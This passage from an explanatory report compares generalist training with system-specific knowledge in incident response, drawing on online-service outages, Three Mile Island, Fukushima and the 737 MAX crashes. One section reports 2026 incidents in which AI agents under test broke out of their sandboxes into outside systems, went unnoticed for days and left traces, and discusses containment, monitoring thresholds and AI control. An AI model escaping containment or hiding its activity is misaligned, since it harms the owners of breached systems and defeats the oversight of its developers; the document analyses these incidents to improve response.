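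This kind of fluency is mostly domain knowledge, which a course can teach. Stamper's complaint is harder to answer, because it concerns one organisation's processes and suppliers. General skills fade too, and Google warns that proficiency in incident management "atrophies quickly" without constant use. Every week, PagerDuty breaks parts of its own services with a trainee in command, so that staff both rehearse the procedure and learn how the system fails. Weekly changes to a system are only a weak reason to give up on learning it, because the team can respond by running such exercises often.

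### More systems than a small team can learn

Suppose a company runs 60 services, each responder can maintain detailed knowledge of five, and each is on call one week in four. To always have someone on call who knows each service, the company needs 12 people on call at a time and 48 in the rotation. A core team with three generalists on call at a time needs only 12 people in the rotation, and it can phone the engineers who maintain the failing service.

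Large incidents can require more knowledge than even the 12 would have. Google presents the GKE outage as one in which no single person could grasp all the details. Forty-one people appeared in the discussion channel, and the response drew on-call engineers from six teams. It used seven task forces over the day, with up to four working at once, few enough for one commander to supervise.

But the smaller core team is cheap only because other people are also on call. The company still pays for engineers with detailed knowledge who agree to answer the phone at night. Google's own review of the outage lists dependence on specialists as a problem. Slides on small-team response by Anx (2021) repeat that the commander needs no deep technical knowledge, but still include primary and backup experts on call.

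Many organisations can't separate coordinating a response from repairing the system. DZone reports that when the incident-software company Blameless informally polled its online community, most organisations had no dedicated commander and trained their on-call engineers to take the role. Blameless' *How to Become a Master at Incident Command* likewise describes commanders who coordinate the response while also repairing the system and writing to their boss. These commanders have to know the system because they have nobody else to ask.

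A cloud provider can't expect three people to learn hundreds of services. That argument for general training is much weaker for a night team that guards one AI developer's training cluster and its sandboxes, because the team has far less to learn.

### When familiarity misleads

Knowing a system's history can make a wrong explanation look right. In May 2017, a Google developer noticed that the company's Home speakers were requesting voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the new software release, which had reached a quarter of users. Another developer attributed the problem to a known bug that the team planned to fix later, so the team raised the limit on server requests and resumed the release. The known bug was causing some of the extra traffic, but most of it came from a new fault. When the release reached every speaker on 3 June, half of users' requests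 failed. A newcomer who didn't know about the old bug wouldn't have made this particular mistake.

The engineers at the Saudi petrochemical plant may have made a similar mistake when they took the first signs of Triton for an equipment failure. Google and PagerDuty both want the commander to guard against this. In an earlier version of Google's chapter, published by USENIX (2015), one of the commander's jobs is to help technical staff avoid "fixating on unhelpful parts of the problem space". PagerDuty warns commanders not to let their own technical knowledge bias the approach they choose.

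But newcomers also become attached to wrong explanations, and may be slower to notice the mistake. Google partly blames the Home failure on miscommunication between the developers of the speakers and the developers of the servers, and those same teams eventually found the cause. The case supports having someone on the call who doesn't share the specialists' assumptions, but not having specialists who know less. During a ten-hour outage in 2017, PagerDuty replaced its engineers and its commander every four hours, partly to let them rest and partly to bring in new ideas.

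### The complaint that AI developers skipped the basics

Starting in July 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under test had broken into outside systems. Many security professionals saw nothing new in the failures. *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026) quotes experts who blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. On 13 October, CSO Online published interviews with about half a dozen security professionals who made the same complaint. The quotations that follow are second-hand, taken from an account of those interviews in *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog.

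Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which sells security training, co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach. He said "there literally was a hole" because OpenAI had not configured its containment correctly. Gary McGraw, who co-founded a research institute on machine-learning security, said the developers "are not as good as they think they are". These complaints about prevention suggest that ordinary security engineers could have built a better sandbox, but they don't show whether those engineers could manage an incident after an agent has left it.

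Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND said that the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". He contrasted OpenAI with Mistral, a French developer that saw its model trying to operate outside the test environment and stopped it. Detecting such behaviour and stopping the model are basic response skills, and Mistral's case suggests that they can be enough if the team acts early.

The security firm IANS gives the most detailed criticism of the response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Jake Williams, one of its experts, says OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory, a shared store for software packages, but didn't add monitoring to catch further attempts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff considered an alert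 on 27 June and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. IANS recommends setting thresholds for when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and predefining steps to isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access.

If Williams is right, better general training might have prevented much of the harm, since increasing surveillance after a known intrusion is standard practice. The thresholds are harder to set, because IANS suggests basing them on signs such as scanning and the use of credentials, which are things an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do. Somebody who knows the test has to specify which machines and credentials are part of it, and a responder with general training can then apply the rule. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security.

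In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between security professionals and the AI safety researchers who see these incidents mainly as a crisis of alignment. They agree that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But they deny that controlling agents only requires applying "30-year-old security methods", and they expect the known methods to fall behind unless developers invest in better ones. They call for research on control, usable tools, and organisational changes that make companies adopt those tools. These points all concern prevention and control, and in their summary of the argument they take no position on who should respond once control fails.

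They note that the agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces. An investigator with general training can follow such traces, but if agents become better at hiding them, responders will depend more on knowing what normal activity looks like in the particular system. Their later AI as Normal Technology essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, adds that the security profession has kept the expected losses from everyday attacks manageable but has no culture of modelling catastrophic risks. A responder whose experience comes from everyday attacks may therefore contain an incident competently and still underestimate how bad a rare one could become.

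## How nuclear plants make a reactor safe without first diagnosing the fault

Nuclear regulators have spent decades planning for rare, severe accidents, and they have tried both giving responders more expertise and reducing how much they need. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to put an engineer on every shift to help the operators work out what was wrong, and to rewrite their emergency instructions so that a crew could keep a reactor cool before anyone had worked it out. American plants have used both measures since then, so there is some evidence about how far one can replace the other.

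### What the crew at Three Mile Island misread

The plant in Pennsylvania had a pressurised water reactor. Water carries heat from the core of such a reactor to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to drive the turbine. A pressure of about 150 times atmospheric keeps the water in the reactor from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which normally has a cushion of steam at the top, holds that pressure steady. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser.

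At four in the morning on 28 March, the main feedwater pumps stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose water. On the control panel, the valve's light went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the power holding the valve open had gone off.

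About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and forced cold water into the reactor, which was what it needed. The operators now had two readings that seemed to conflict. The pressure was falling, as it would if the reactor were leaking, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising, as if the reactor had too much water. Both readings were accurate. The leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so water rushed towards it. The falling pressure also let water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed more water into the pressuriser.

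The operators had been trained to watch the water level in the pressuriser and never let the tank fill completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure could jump and damage the pipes. Less than five minutes into the accident, they cut back the emergency pumps. The leak went on for more than two hours, the water fell below the top of the core, and about half the core melted.

The crew lacked the domain knowledge that the level in the pressuriser can rise while the reactor is losing water. They knew their own plant's history, but it misled them. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, a sign that the valve was open, but a small leak had been running into that pipe for some time, so the operators were used to high readings there. Closing a second valve on the same line finally stopped the loss of water. One operator told the presidential commission on the accident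 that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested this, and that they closed the valve because they couldn't think of anything else to do.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they closed the second valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, against 97 per cent at Three Mile Island, so it had much less heat to lose and the core was not damaged. One of the manufacturer's engineers saw what could have happened at full power, and in February 1978 he urged the company to tell its customers not to stop the emergency pumps so early, but the operators at Three Mile Island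 never received the warning.

So more than a year before the accident, people at the manufacturer had the knowledge that could have saved the reactor. The crew might have learned it by phoning them, but they thought they had too much water and had no reason to ask about a leak. A core team that relies on calling specialists when it needs them has the same problem, because it first has to notice that it has misunderstood something.

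### An engineer on every shift

Complex faults place high demands on operators. According to NRC's *Task I.A*, the staffing reforms were meant to ensure that enough people with the right qualifications were on shift at all times. One reform created the Shift Technical Advisor, a specialist who works alongside the operators. Under the requirement the NRC set out in November 1980, advisors needed a degree in engineering or science, or an equivalent education, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. They also had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes.

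Advisors, who don't run the response, are supposed to stand back and check whether the crew's explanation fits the readings. At Three Mile Island, an advisor could have looked up the boiling point of water at the reactor's pressure, compared it with the reactor's temperature, and seen that the water was boiling. That would have been enough to show that the reactor didn't have too much water.

The NRC first meant the post to be temporary, until plants had better-educated supervisors and better control rooms. In July 1981, the questions that NRC staff listed for a new rule on shift staffing still included whether to require advisors or shift engineers at all. The Commission approved the rule in April 1983, when most plants' licences already required nearly everything in it.

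A policy statement in October 1985 let each plant either keep a separate advisor or give the job to a senior operator with a suitable degree or equivalent qualification. The NRC preferred the second arrangement. A crew is more likely to trust an engineer who has run the plant, but combining the roles removes the one person whose only job was to stand back and think. A senior operator already has other duties in an emergency, and may be the person whose explanation needs checking.

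Separate advisors could lose their independence too. By the early 1990s the NRC was worried that some plants gave them other duties in emergencies. An advisor who spends the first half-hour phoning the authorities can't give much of a second opinion. Any organisation that keeps a technical specialist on call could make the same mistake, because responders often need extra help in an emergency.

### Acting on symptoms

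Many investigations of the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the rules for nuclear plants should account for human factors, according to NRC's *Section 4 Human Factors Issues*. The emergency procedures were an obvious place to start. Before 1979, plants mostly had a separate procedure for each kind of accident, so operators had to diagnose the accident before they could choose the right procedure. The crew at Three Mile Island didn't realise they had a leak, so a good procedure for leaks was no use to them.

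The new procedures were symptom-based, meaning that they depended on what the instruments showed. After any emergency shutdown, the crew starts with the same set of steps, which check the main systems and lead to more specific instructions if certain readings are abnormal. Meanwhile, somebody keeps watch on a short list of critical safety functions. In the version for reactors made by Westinghouse, there are six:

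1. keeping the chain reaction stopped
2. cooling the core
3. keeping a heat sink, somewhere for the heat to go
4. protecting the reactor vessel from cracking
5. protecting the containment building around the reactor
6. keeping the right amount of water in the reactor

Each safety function has a small decision tree that uses a few readings to assign it a colour. If a function turns red, the crew stops what it is doing and starts the procedure for restoring that function, whatever caused the problem. The list of procedures can be short because there are far fewer functions than faults. A plant with only 100 parts that could fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures, too many to write a procedure for each.

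The new rules would probably have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes the conditions under which crews at one plant could cut back emergency water. The pressuriser had to be more than 4 per cent full, and the reactor pressure had to be stable or rising. At Three Mile Island the level was high enough but the pressure was falling, so the operators would have had to leave the pumps on. They wouldn't have needed to know about the relief valve, or even that there was a leak.

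The procedure for losing the heat sink shows how this works when several things have failed. If no feedwater reaches the steam generators, they boil dry, and the heat that the fuel still produces has nowhere to go. In simplified form, the crew takes these steps:

1. Check that the reactor needs the steam generators. If it has a large leak, the escaping water already carries the heat away, and the crew follows the procedure for leaks instead.
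2. Try to get water from the backup feedwater pumps.
3. Stop the large pumps that circulate water through the reactor, because they add heat of their own.
4. Try to restart the main feedwater pumps.
5. Try the condensate pumps, which normally supply the main feedwater pumps. They are too weak to push water into a steam generator at its usual pressure, so the crew has to lower that pressure. Doing so would set off the emergency water pumps automatically. The crew therefore first opens the relief valve until the pressure in the reactor drops below a set value, 1,920 pounds per square inch at one plant, then closes the valve and blocks the automatic signal.
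6. If none of this works and the steam generators are nearly dry, start the emergency pumps and open the relief valves. Cold water flows in and hot water flows out, so the crew cools the core by creating a leak on purpose.

The crew doesn't need to know why the feedwater stopped. They try one source of water after another in an order worked out in advance, and they can use the last resort even if they never find the fault. This procedure is a much more elaborate version of the generic mitigations that Mace recommends for online services.

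Writing the procedure still required detailed knowledge of the plant. The fifth step disables an automatic safeguard by blocking its signal, so an engineer had to work out beforehand that this was acceptable and add a caution that the crew might have to start the emergency pumps by hand. Symptom-based procedures move much of the system-specific knowledge from the people on shift to the people who write the instructions. These procedures also need a safe state to aim for, and it is less clear that an AI system has one.

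### Where the procedures ran out

Some people thought that operators with such detailed instructions only had to read the steps and carry them out. Roth and Mumaw of Westinghouse and Lewis of the NRC tested this on training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, including crews currently on shift and office staff who were keeping up their operating licences. Each crew handled one or two difficult emergencies without knowing in advance what would go wrong. The researchers analysed videotapes of 38 runs.

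Crews had to reason for themselves in six kinds of situation. Sometimes a step required them to find a fault but didn't include instructions for finding it, or they couldn't reach the procedure that covered the fault. Sometimes they had to decide whether a strange reading came from a new fault or from their own actions. They also had to recognise when a step, or a whole sequence of steps, no longer suited the state of the plant, and to choose between conflicting safety goals.

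The first emergency was a leak from the reactor into a separate low-pressure cooling system whose pipes couldn't withstand the reactor's pressure. It looked like an ordinary leak inside the containment building, because a relief valve on the cooling system released water into a tank there, and radiation alarms sounded when the tank burst. At the first plant, a pipe then broke in a neighbouring building. The crews eventually reached an instruction to find and stop the leak, but the procedures contained no further guidance.

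Eight of the 11 crews at that plant found a single explanation that fitted all the symptoms. Two decided that they had two separate leaks, and one concluded only that something was wrong in the low-pressure system. Noticing an early alarm from that system made a large difference. Four of the five crews that noticed it identified the problem early, when in a real accident they might still have stopped the leak before the pipe broke. Of the six that missed it, four located the problem only after an instructor, playing an operator in the other building, phoned with information.

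One crew missed the alarm at first but still solved the problem without the phone call. Twenty-nine minutes after the reactor shut down, they reached the instruction to find the leak. They used the plant's drawings to go through everything that could be feeding the burst tank, and first suspected the seals on the reactor's pumps. Before they closed a valve to test this, the operator directing the crew asked, "what's the consequence of closing it?" Closing it didn't stop the leak, so they returned to the drawings and checked the printed record of alarms, where they found the one they had missed. About 12 minutes into the search, one of them suggested that water was flowing backwards through the low-pressure system.

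This crew looked up the answer, which suggests that responders don't need to memorise every fact about a system. But they knew what could feed the tank and how to read the drawings, and they could tell that shutting off the low-pressure pump would do no harm at that moment. Someone new to the plant could have taken much longer with the same drawings.

Many crews were cautious about acting outside the procedures. Ten of the 11 considered closing a valve that might stop the leak. Six closed it straight away, and four waited, three of them because they had no written instruction. Roth and colleagues found that crews asked whether they needed the system they were about to shut off, whether they could reverse the action, and whether anything else could do the same job. Anyone can learn to ask these questions, but the crews needed knowledge of the plant to answer them.

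The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews in the analysis couldn't reach it by following the instructions. The instructions led to it only from a step where crews checked for radiation in the neighbouring building. Six crews reached that step before the radiation appeared, and two never reached it. The procedure's writers knew about this accident but hadn't allowed for crews reaching the step before the radiation appeared.

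Five of the nine crews realised that the leak was unusual because pressure and humidity inside containment were lower than an ordinary leak would have produced, given how fast the reactor's pressure was falling. To notice this, they had to know what an ordinary leak looked like. This is different from following a symptom, since no alarm sounds when an expected reading fails to appear.

Another crew at that plant got stuck in a loop. One procedure required them to turn off some of the pumps because the pressure was rising. With the pumps off, the pressure fell, and the procedure required them to go back and turn the pumps on again. The pumps were only just keeping up with the leak, so this could have continued indefinitely. The Shift Technical Advisor noticed the loop and suggested leaving the pumps off until the crew had passed the step that caused it, so that they could move on to cooling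 the reactor. A procedure expert later thought it would have been better to turn the pumps on and ignore the instruction to turn them off again. Even so, the advisor had done what the NRC created his post for, and to do it he had to understand how the procedures fitted together.

Some readings were ambiguous because the crew had caused them. At one step, crews had to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". It was falling for many crews, but they were deliberately cooling the reactor, which lowers that pressure anyway. Their training allowed them to count such a fall as stable if they could rule out a broken steam pipe. At the first plant, five of the six crews in this position counted it as stable and moved on, although following the words literally would have sent them back to the beginning.

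The second emergency combined a loss of feedwater with a leaking relief valve whose indicator showed it as closed, much as at Three Mile Island. Most crews found the leak, although the heat-sink procedure didn't cover it. They did worse when they had to weigh the benefits and risks of a countermeasure. At the first plant, starting the emergency pumps would have replaced the lost water but could have delayed the return of the feedwater. The only guidance was a caution that crews might need to start the pumps by hand if conditions got worse. Most crews didn't realise that this left the decision to them, and few seem to have considered the trade-off. Most waited until the readings met a more definite condition.

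At the second plant, the crews restored feedwater through the condensate pumps and then had to return to their earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have cut off the feedwater again, but most crews noticed and skipped them. The relief valve was still leaking, but two crews wrongly attributed the falling pressure to their own cooling of the reactor and decided not to start the emergency pumps.

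In each version of the two emergencies, at least one crew, or about 10 per cent, had trouble finding the fault or failed to deal with it properly. Roth and colleagues concluded that following the procedures by rote would still eventually have prevented severe core damage in every case. But the plant would have lost a lot of cooling water first, and in one version the water in the reactor vessel would have dropped below the 40 per cent mark. The operators' knowledge usually let them do better than that.

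General skills also mattered. In the leak scenarios, some crews split into two groups, one to look for the leak and the other to continue with the procedures, while other crews alternated between the two jobs. At the first plant, four crews that split up took an average of 34 minutes to reach the cooling procedure, and three that alternated took 42. At the second plant, two crews that split up averaged 32 minutes, and seven that alternated averaged 56. These samples are very small, but the result fits the advice in incident-command training to separate jobs and keep one person informed about both.

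The researchers deliberately made the scenarios hard, so the study can't show how often real crews face such problems. Some evidence comes from NRC investigators, who studied 17 real events between 1990 and 1992 and estimated that these were a quarter to a third of the events that significantly challenged crews over two and a half years. That implies 51 to 68 such events, or roughly 20 to 27 a year across about 110 American reactors. Hard events were therefore uncommon at any one plant but fairly common across the industry, though some may not have exposed a gap in the procedures.

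The study also has no comparison group of outsiders. Everyone in it had trained on that plant, so the results show that plant knowledge was useful, but not how capable outsiders would have done with the same procedures and a specialist on the phone. Roth and colleagues say that their results don't settle the argument. A critic could still argue that operators should simply follow the steps, or that engineers should rewrite the procedures whenever they find a gap. Roth and colleagues prefer to train crews to reason about the plant, because they doubt that anyone can foresee every combination of faults. The loop and the unreachable procedure support this view, since both arose from the timing of events.

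### Fukushima and the loss of the instruments

Symptom-based procedures depend on the crew being able to see the symptoms. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Unit 1 lost both its main power supply and its batteries, and most control room instruments stopped working.

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that works without pumps. Steam from the reactor rises into pipes that run through a tank of cold water, turns back into water and flows down into the reactor. The system had started automatically after the earthquake, and the operators had been opening and closing a valve to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. The valve happened to be closed when the tsunami arrived. The loss of battery power also triggered a signal to close other valves in the system. The designers had included this signal to seal off a broken pipe.

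The operators couldn't tell whether the condenser was working, and none of them had used it in earnest before that day. Early in the evening some battery power came back, and the indicator lights showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw a little steam leaving the building, a sign that the condenser was running, but the steam soon stopped. They worried that the tank had run dry and closed a valve again. The managers in the plant's emergency centre and at the company's headquarters in Tokyo still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor.

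The plant's design documents included the system-specific fact that a loss of battery power would close the valves. A responder who knew this would have suspected straight away that Unit 1 had no cooling, and could have made it the first priority. Instead, fire engines began pumping water into the reactor only early the next morning, after the core had melted. Knowing the fact might not have allowed responders to prevent the meltdown, because the core began to come out of the water within a few hours and flooding and debris slowed every task. But the accident is a stronger case for detailed knowledge than the Triton attack, because it moved fast and the missing fact would have changed what the responders did first.

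A simple general rule could have led them to the same decision. If responders can't confirm that a safety function is working, they should assume that it has stopped. A team that had never heard of the isolation condenser could still have asked what was cooling the core and how anyone knew. In the first hours, nobody did know. The drawback of the rule is that a team that has lost most of its instruments may have to treat every function as failed, and it can't restore them all at once. Detailed knowledge then helps it choose which one to restore first.

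### The explosion that could not happen

Experts far from the plant can also get things wrong. Two days after the accident at Three Mile Island, officials knew that a large hydrogen bubble had collected at the top of the reactor vessel. Hydrogen can't burn without oxygen, but NRC officials in Maryland feared that radiation was splitting the cooling water into hydrogen and oxygen, and would produce enough oxygen for the bubble to explode. They asked outside experts for calculations, and some estimates suggested the mixture could become dangerous within days.

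Victor Stello, an NRC official at the plant, thought they were wrong. Operators normally dissolve hydrogen in the cooling water of pressurised water reactors so that it combines with any free oxygen to form water. With so much hydrogen in the reactor, oxygen couldn't accumulate. By Sunday 1 April, when President Carter visited the plant, other experts were confirming this. News reports of a possible explosion had frightened people living nearby, and officials had discussed evacuating a larger area.

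The missing fact was domain knowledge, since it applied to every reactor of this type. The officials in Maryland had plenty of experts to call, but they mostly asked how fast the radiation would produce oxygen, when they also needed to ask whether the oxygen would last. The episode doesn't show that people at a plant have better judgement than people elsewhere. When hydrogen burned in the containment building on the first afternoon, the instruments recorded a sharp rise in pressure, but most of the people in the control room didn't understand what it meant.

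### Reactors that need fewer people

Some newer designs rely less on the crew's knowledge. NuScale, an American company, has designed small reactors that sit in a large pool of water. If the power fails, valves move to positions that let water circulate by itself and carry the heat into the pool, without any action by the crew. In 2021 the NRC accepted the company's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 of these reactors from one control room without a Shift Technical Advisor. NuScale argued that the plant is simple and highly automated, and that operators have few urgent tasks in an accident. It also tested crews on a simulator.

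The NRC took a similar approach in 10 CFR Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. The version it proposed in October 2024 did not require a Shift Technical Advisor at every plant. Instead, a company would have to explain how its operators could get engineering expertise in situations that their procedures and training didn't cover. The proposal allowed the engineer to be off site, on the grounds that a reactor that stays cool without prompt human action gives the crew time to get advice.

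This reasoning depends on the reactor staying cool by itself. The isolation condenser at Fukushima needed no pumps either, but it stopped working when its valves closed. NuScale's engineers chose valves that move to the cooling position when they lose power, so operators wouldn't have to remember how a power failure affects the valves.

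## Whether a general drill can replace knowledge of one automated function in an aircraft

Aircraft designers also decide what pilots don't need to know. Boeing added an automatic function to the 737 MAX but left it out of the pilots' manuals and training. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a failure of the function with a drill they already knew. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The official investigations documented in unusual detail how well the drill worked for crews who did not know the system.

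### How aviation divides the knowledge

A pilot's licence covers flying in general, including navigation, weather and how a wing produces lift. To fly an airliner, a pilot also needs a type rating, which qualifies them to fly one type of aircraft after training on its systems. In the United States, one rating covers every version of the Boeing 737, so a pilot who moves from an older version to the MAX only has to learn the differences.

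Manufacturers write checklists for the failures they foresee. Crews memorise the steps that are too urgent to look up, which are called memory items. The 737's checklist for unreliable airspeed begins with four of them. Boeing warns in its handbook that "it is not possible to develop checklists for all conceivable situations", and expects captains to use their judgement and combine checklists if necessary. A crew with enough time can also radio the airline's engineers.

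A type rating falls between domain knowledge and system-specific knowledge, because it covers hundreds of nearly identical aircraft. Each aircraft's maintenance log records facts specific to it, such as which sensor an engineer replaced yesterday, and the captain is supposed to check the log before departure.

### The function and the drill

An airliner's horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, helps hold the nose at the right angle. Pilots trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser with an electric motor, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels on the stabiliser's rear edge.

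The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

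A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. Boeing classified this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives Boeing's reasoning. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier, and would pull back and retrim without needing a special procedure. If the nose-down trimming continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing drill: hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle, flip two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, and trim by hand.

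Like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, the runaway stabiliser drill doesn't require anyone to know the cause. Disconnecting the motor stops the stabiliser from moving whether the fault is in a switch, a wire or software. If pilots could reliably recognise a runaway stabiliser, they would have little need to know about MCAS.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could recover using the column alone, without the cutout switches. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause such a failure, so the pilots had none of the other alarms it would set off. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing did not examine repeated activations either. An incident exercise has the same weakness if it includes a stolen key but leaves out the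 other alarms a real theft would trigger.

### Three flights with the same kind of fault

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the crew's actions. Just after take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn that the wing was about to lose lift, and it continued until landing. The screens also showed that the captain's airspeed reading disagreed with the first officer's. The captain handed over control, compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument, and decided that his own was wrong.

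A third pilot, travelling in a spare cockpit seat, then warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain decided he had a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor. A few minutes later he turned it back on, but the trimming resumed almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor for the rest of the flight.

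This flight is good evidence that a general drill can be enough. The crew contained the MCAS failure even though their manuals and training had not covered MCAS. The captain reported that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". That older system also moves the stabiliser automatically, so his knowledge of the 737 probably helped him see that the movement was abnormal.

The crew also had some advantages. The third pilot noticed the dive while the captain was reaching for a checklist, and an engineer had told the captain about the new sensor before departure. KNKT thought that conversation might have helped the crew identify the problem. Even so, they did not identify it quickly. The captain moved the cutout switches at 14:28:08, nearly two and a half minutes after he reported an instrument failure to air traffic control at 14:25:46.

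After landing, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. KNKT attributed the omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were related. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still installed. The drill had contained the failure, but without a diagnosis the captain didn't know which facts the engineer needed.

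The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610 with another crew. The captain recognised that the airspeed was unreliable and asked the first officer to carry out the memory items. The first officer did not do them, and he found the checklist and began to read it only after about four minutes and a second request. Even without the delay, he couldn't have completed it, because one step required the crew to compare airspeeds once the aircraft was stable and in trim, and MCAS kept putting it out of trim.

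This crew never treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The captain repeatedly countered MCAS with his trim switches and held the altitude. Near the end he gave the first officer control without telling him about this. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations added to the error, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

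Nine days after that crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the flight manual. The new text described how a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trimming and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had a similar sensor failure. The crew discussed the switches after the second MCAS activation and moved them soon afterwards. But the switches disconnect the motor and leave the stabiliser where it is, and the crew had not returned it to a safe position first. They had to keep pulling back on the column. According to early Ethiopian findings that KNKT summarised, they also found that trimming by hand did not work. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim moved again, so the switches were apparently back on. MCAS then activated once more.

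### How long the crews took to respond

In its coverage of the Indonesian investigation, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Boeing assumed a crew could deal correctly with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, although crews did not know the system existed. According to AirlineRatings, the three-second figure came from FAA guidance, and the Lion Air pilots took longer.

The NTSB report describes an assumption that pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, but it doesn't give a number of seconds. Its timeline for the Ethiopian flight shows that a real response could be much slower. The first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended. He therefore started trimming about 12 seconds after the movement began, four times the assumed limit of three seconds, and he corrected only part of the movement.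 He may have pulled back on the column sooner, so the comparison applies best to trimming.

All three crews had a stick shaker and warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the Ethiopian crew also had a general caution alert. On each flight, a single bad sensor caused all of these because several systems used its readings and reacted separately. The NTSB found that the crews had no tool for identifying the most effective response. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots, and it asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for such effects.

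### Missing knowledge, too many alarms and a bad design

After MCAS had activated twice, the crew of Flight 610 extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so the automatic trimming stopped. The crew then retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. A pilot who knew that extending the flaps disabled MCAS could have left them out and returned to the airport.

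Knowing that MCAS restarts after five seconds would also have helped the pilots. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trimming as a runaway, and the drill covered a motor that would not stop. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed against it, so each correction seemed to work, and then the nose went down again. Indonesian investigators told victims' families that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019).

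Even pilots who knew all about MCAS would have had a shaking column and conflicting instruments, and they might still have started with the airspeed checklist. But KNKT judged that the workload on Flight 610 should have been manageable before MCAS activated, despite the stick shaker and the warnings. In Boeing's simulator, pilots had coped with the stabiliser movement when it happened without those alarms. The two problems together were much harder to handle than either alone.

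The original design of MCAS made both problems worse. It relied on one sensor and could add more nose-down trim each time it restarted. According to AirInsight, the Indonesian investigation found that the accumulated error could exceed what pilots could correct with the column, contrary to Boeing's assumption. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always override it with the column, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. These changes make it much less dangerous for pilots not to know about MCAS.

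Three flights with different crews can't show how much each factor contributed. Training records showed that the first officer on Flight 610 had difficulty handling the aircraft and choosing checklists, so a more capable pilot might have coped without knowing about MCAS. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the board did not analyse the pilots' actions in its 2019 recommendations.

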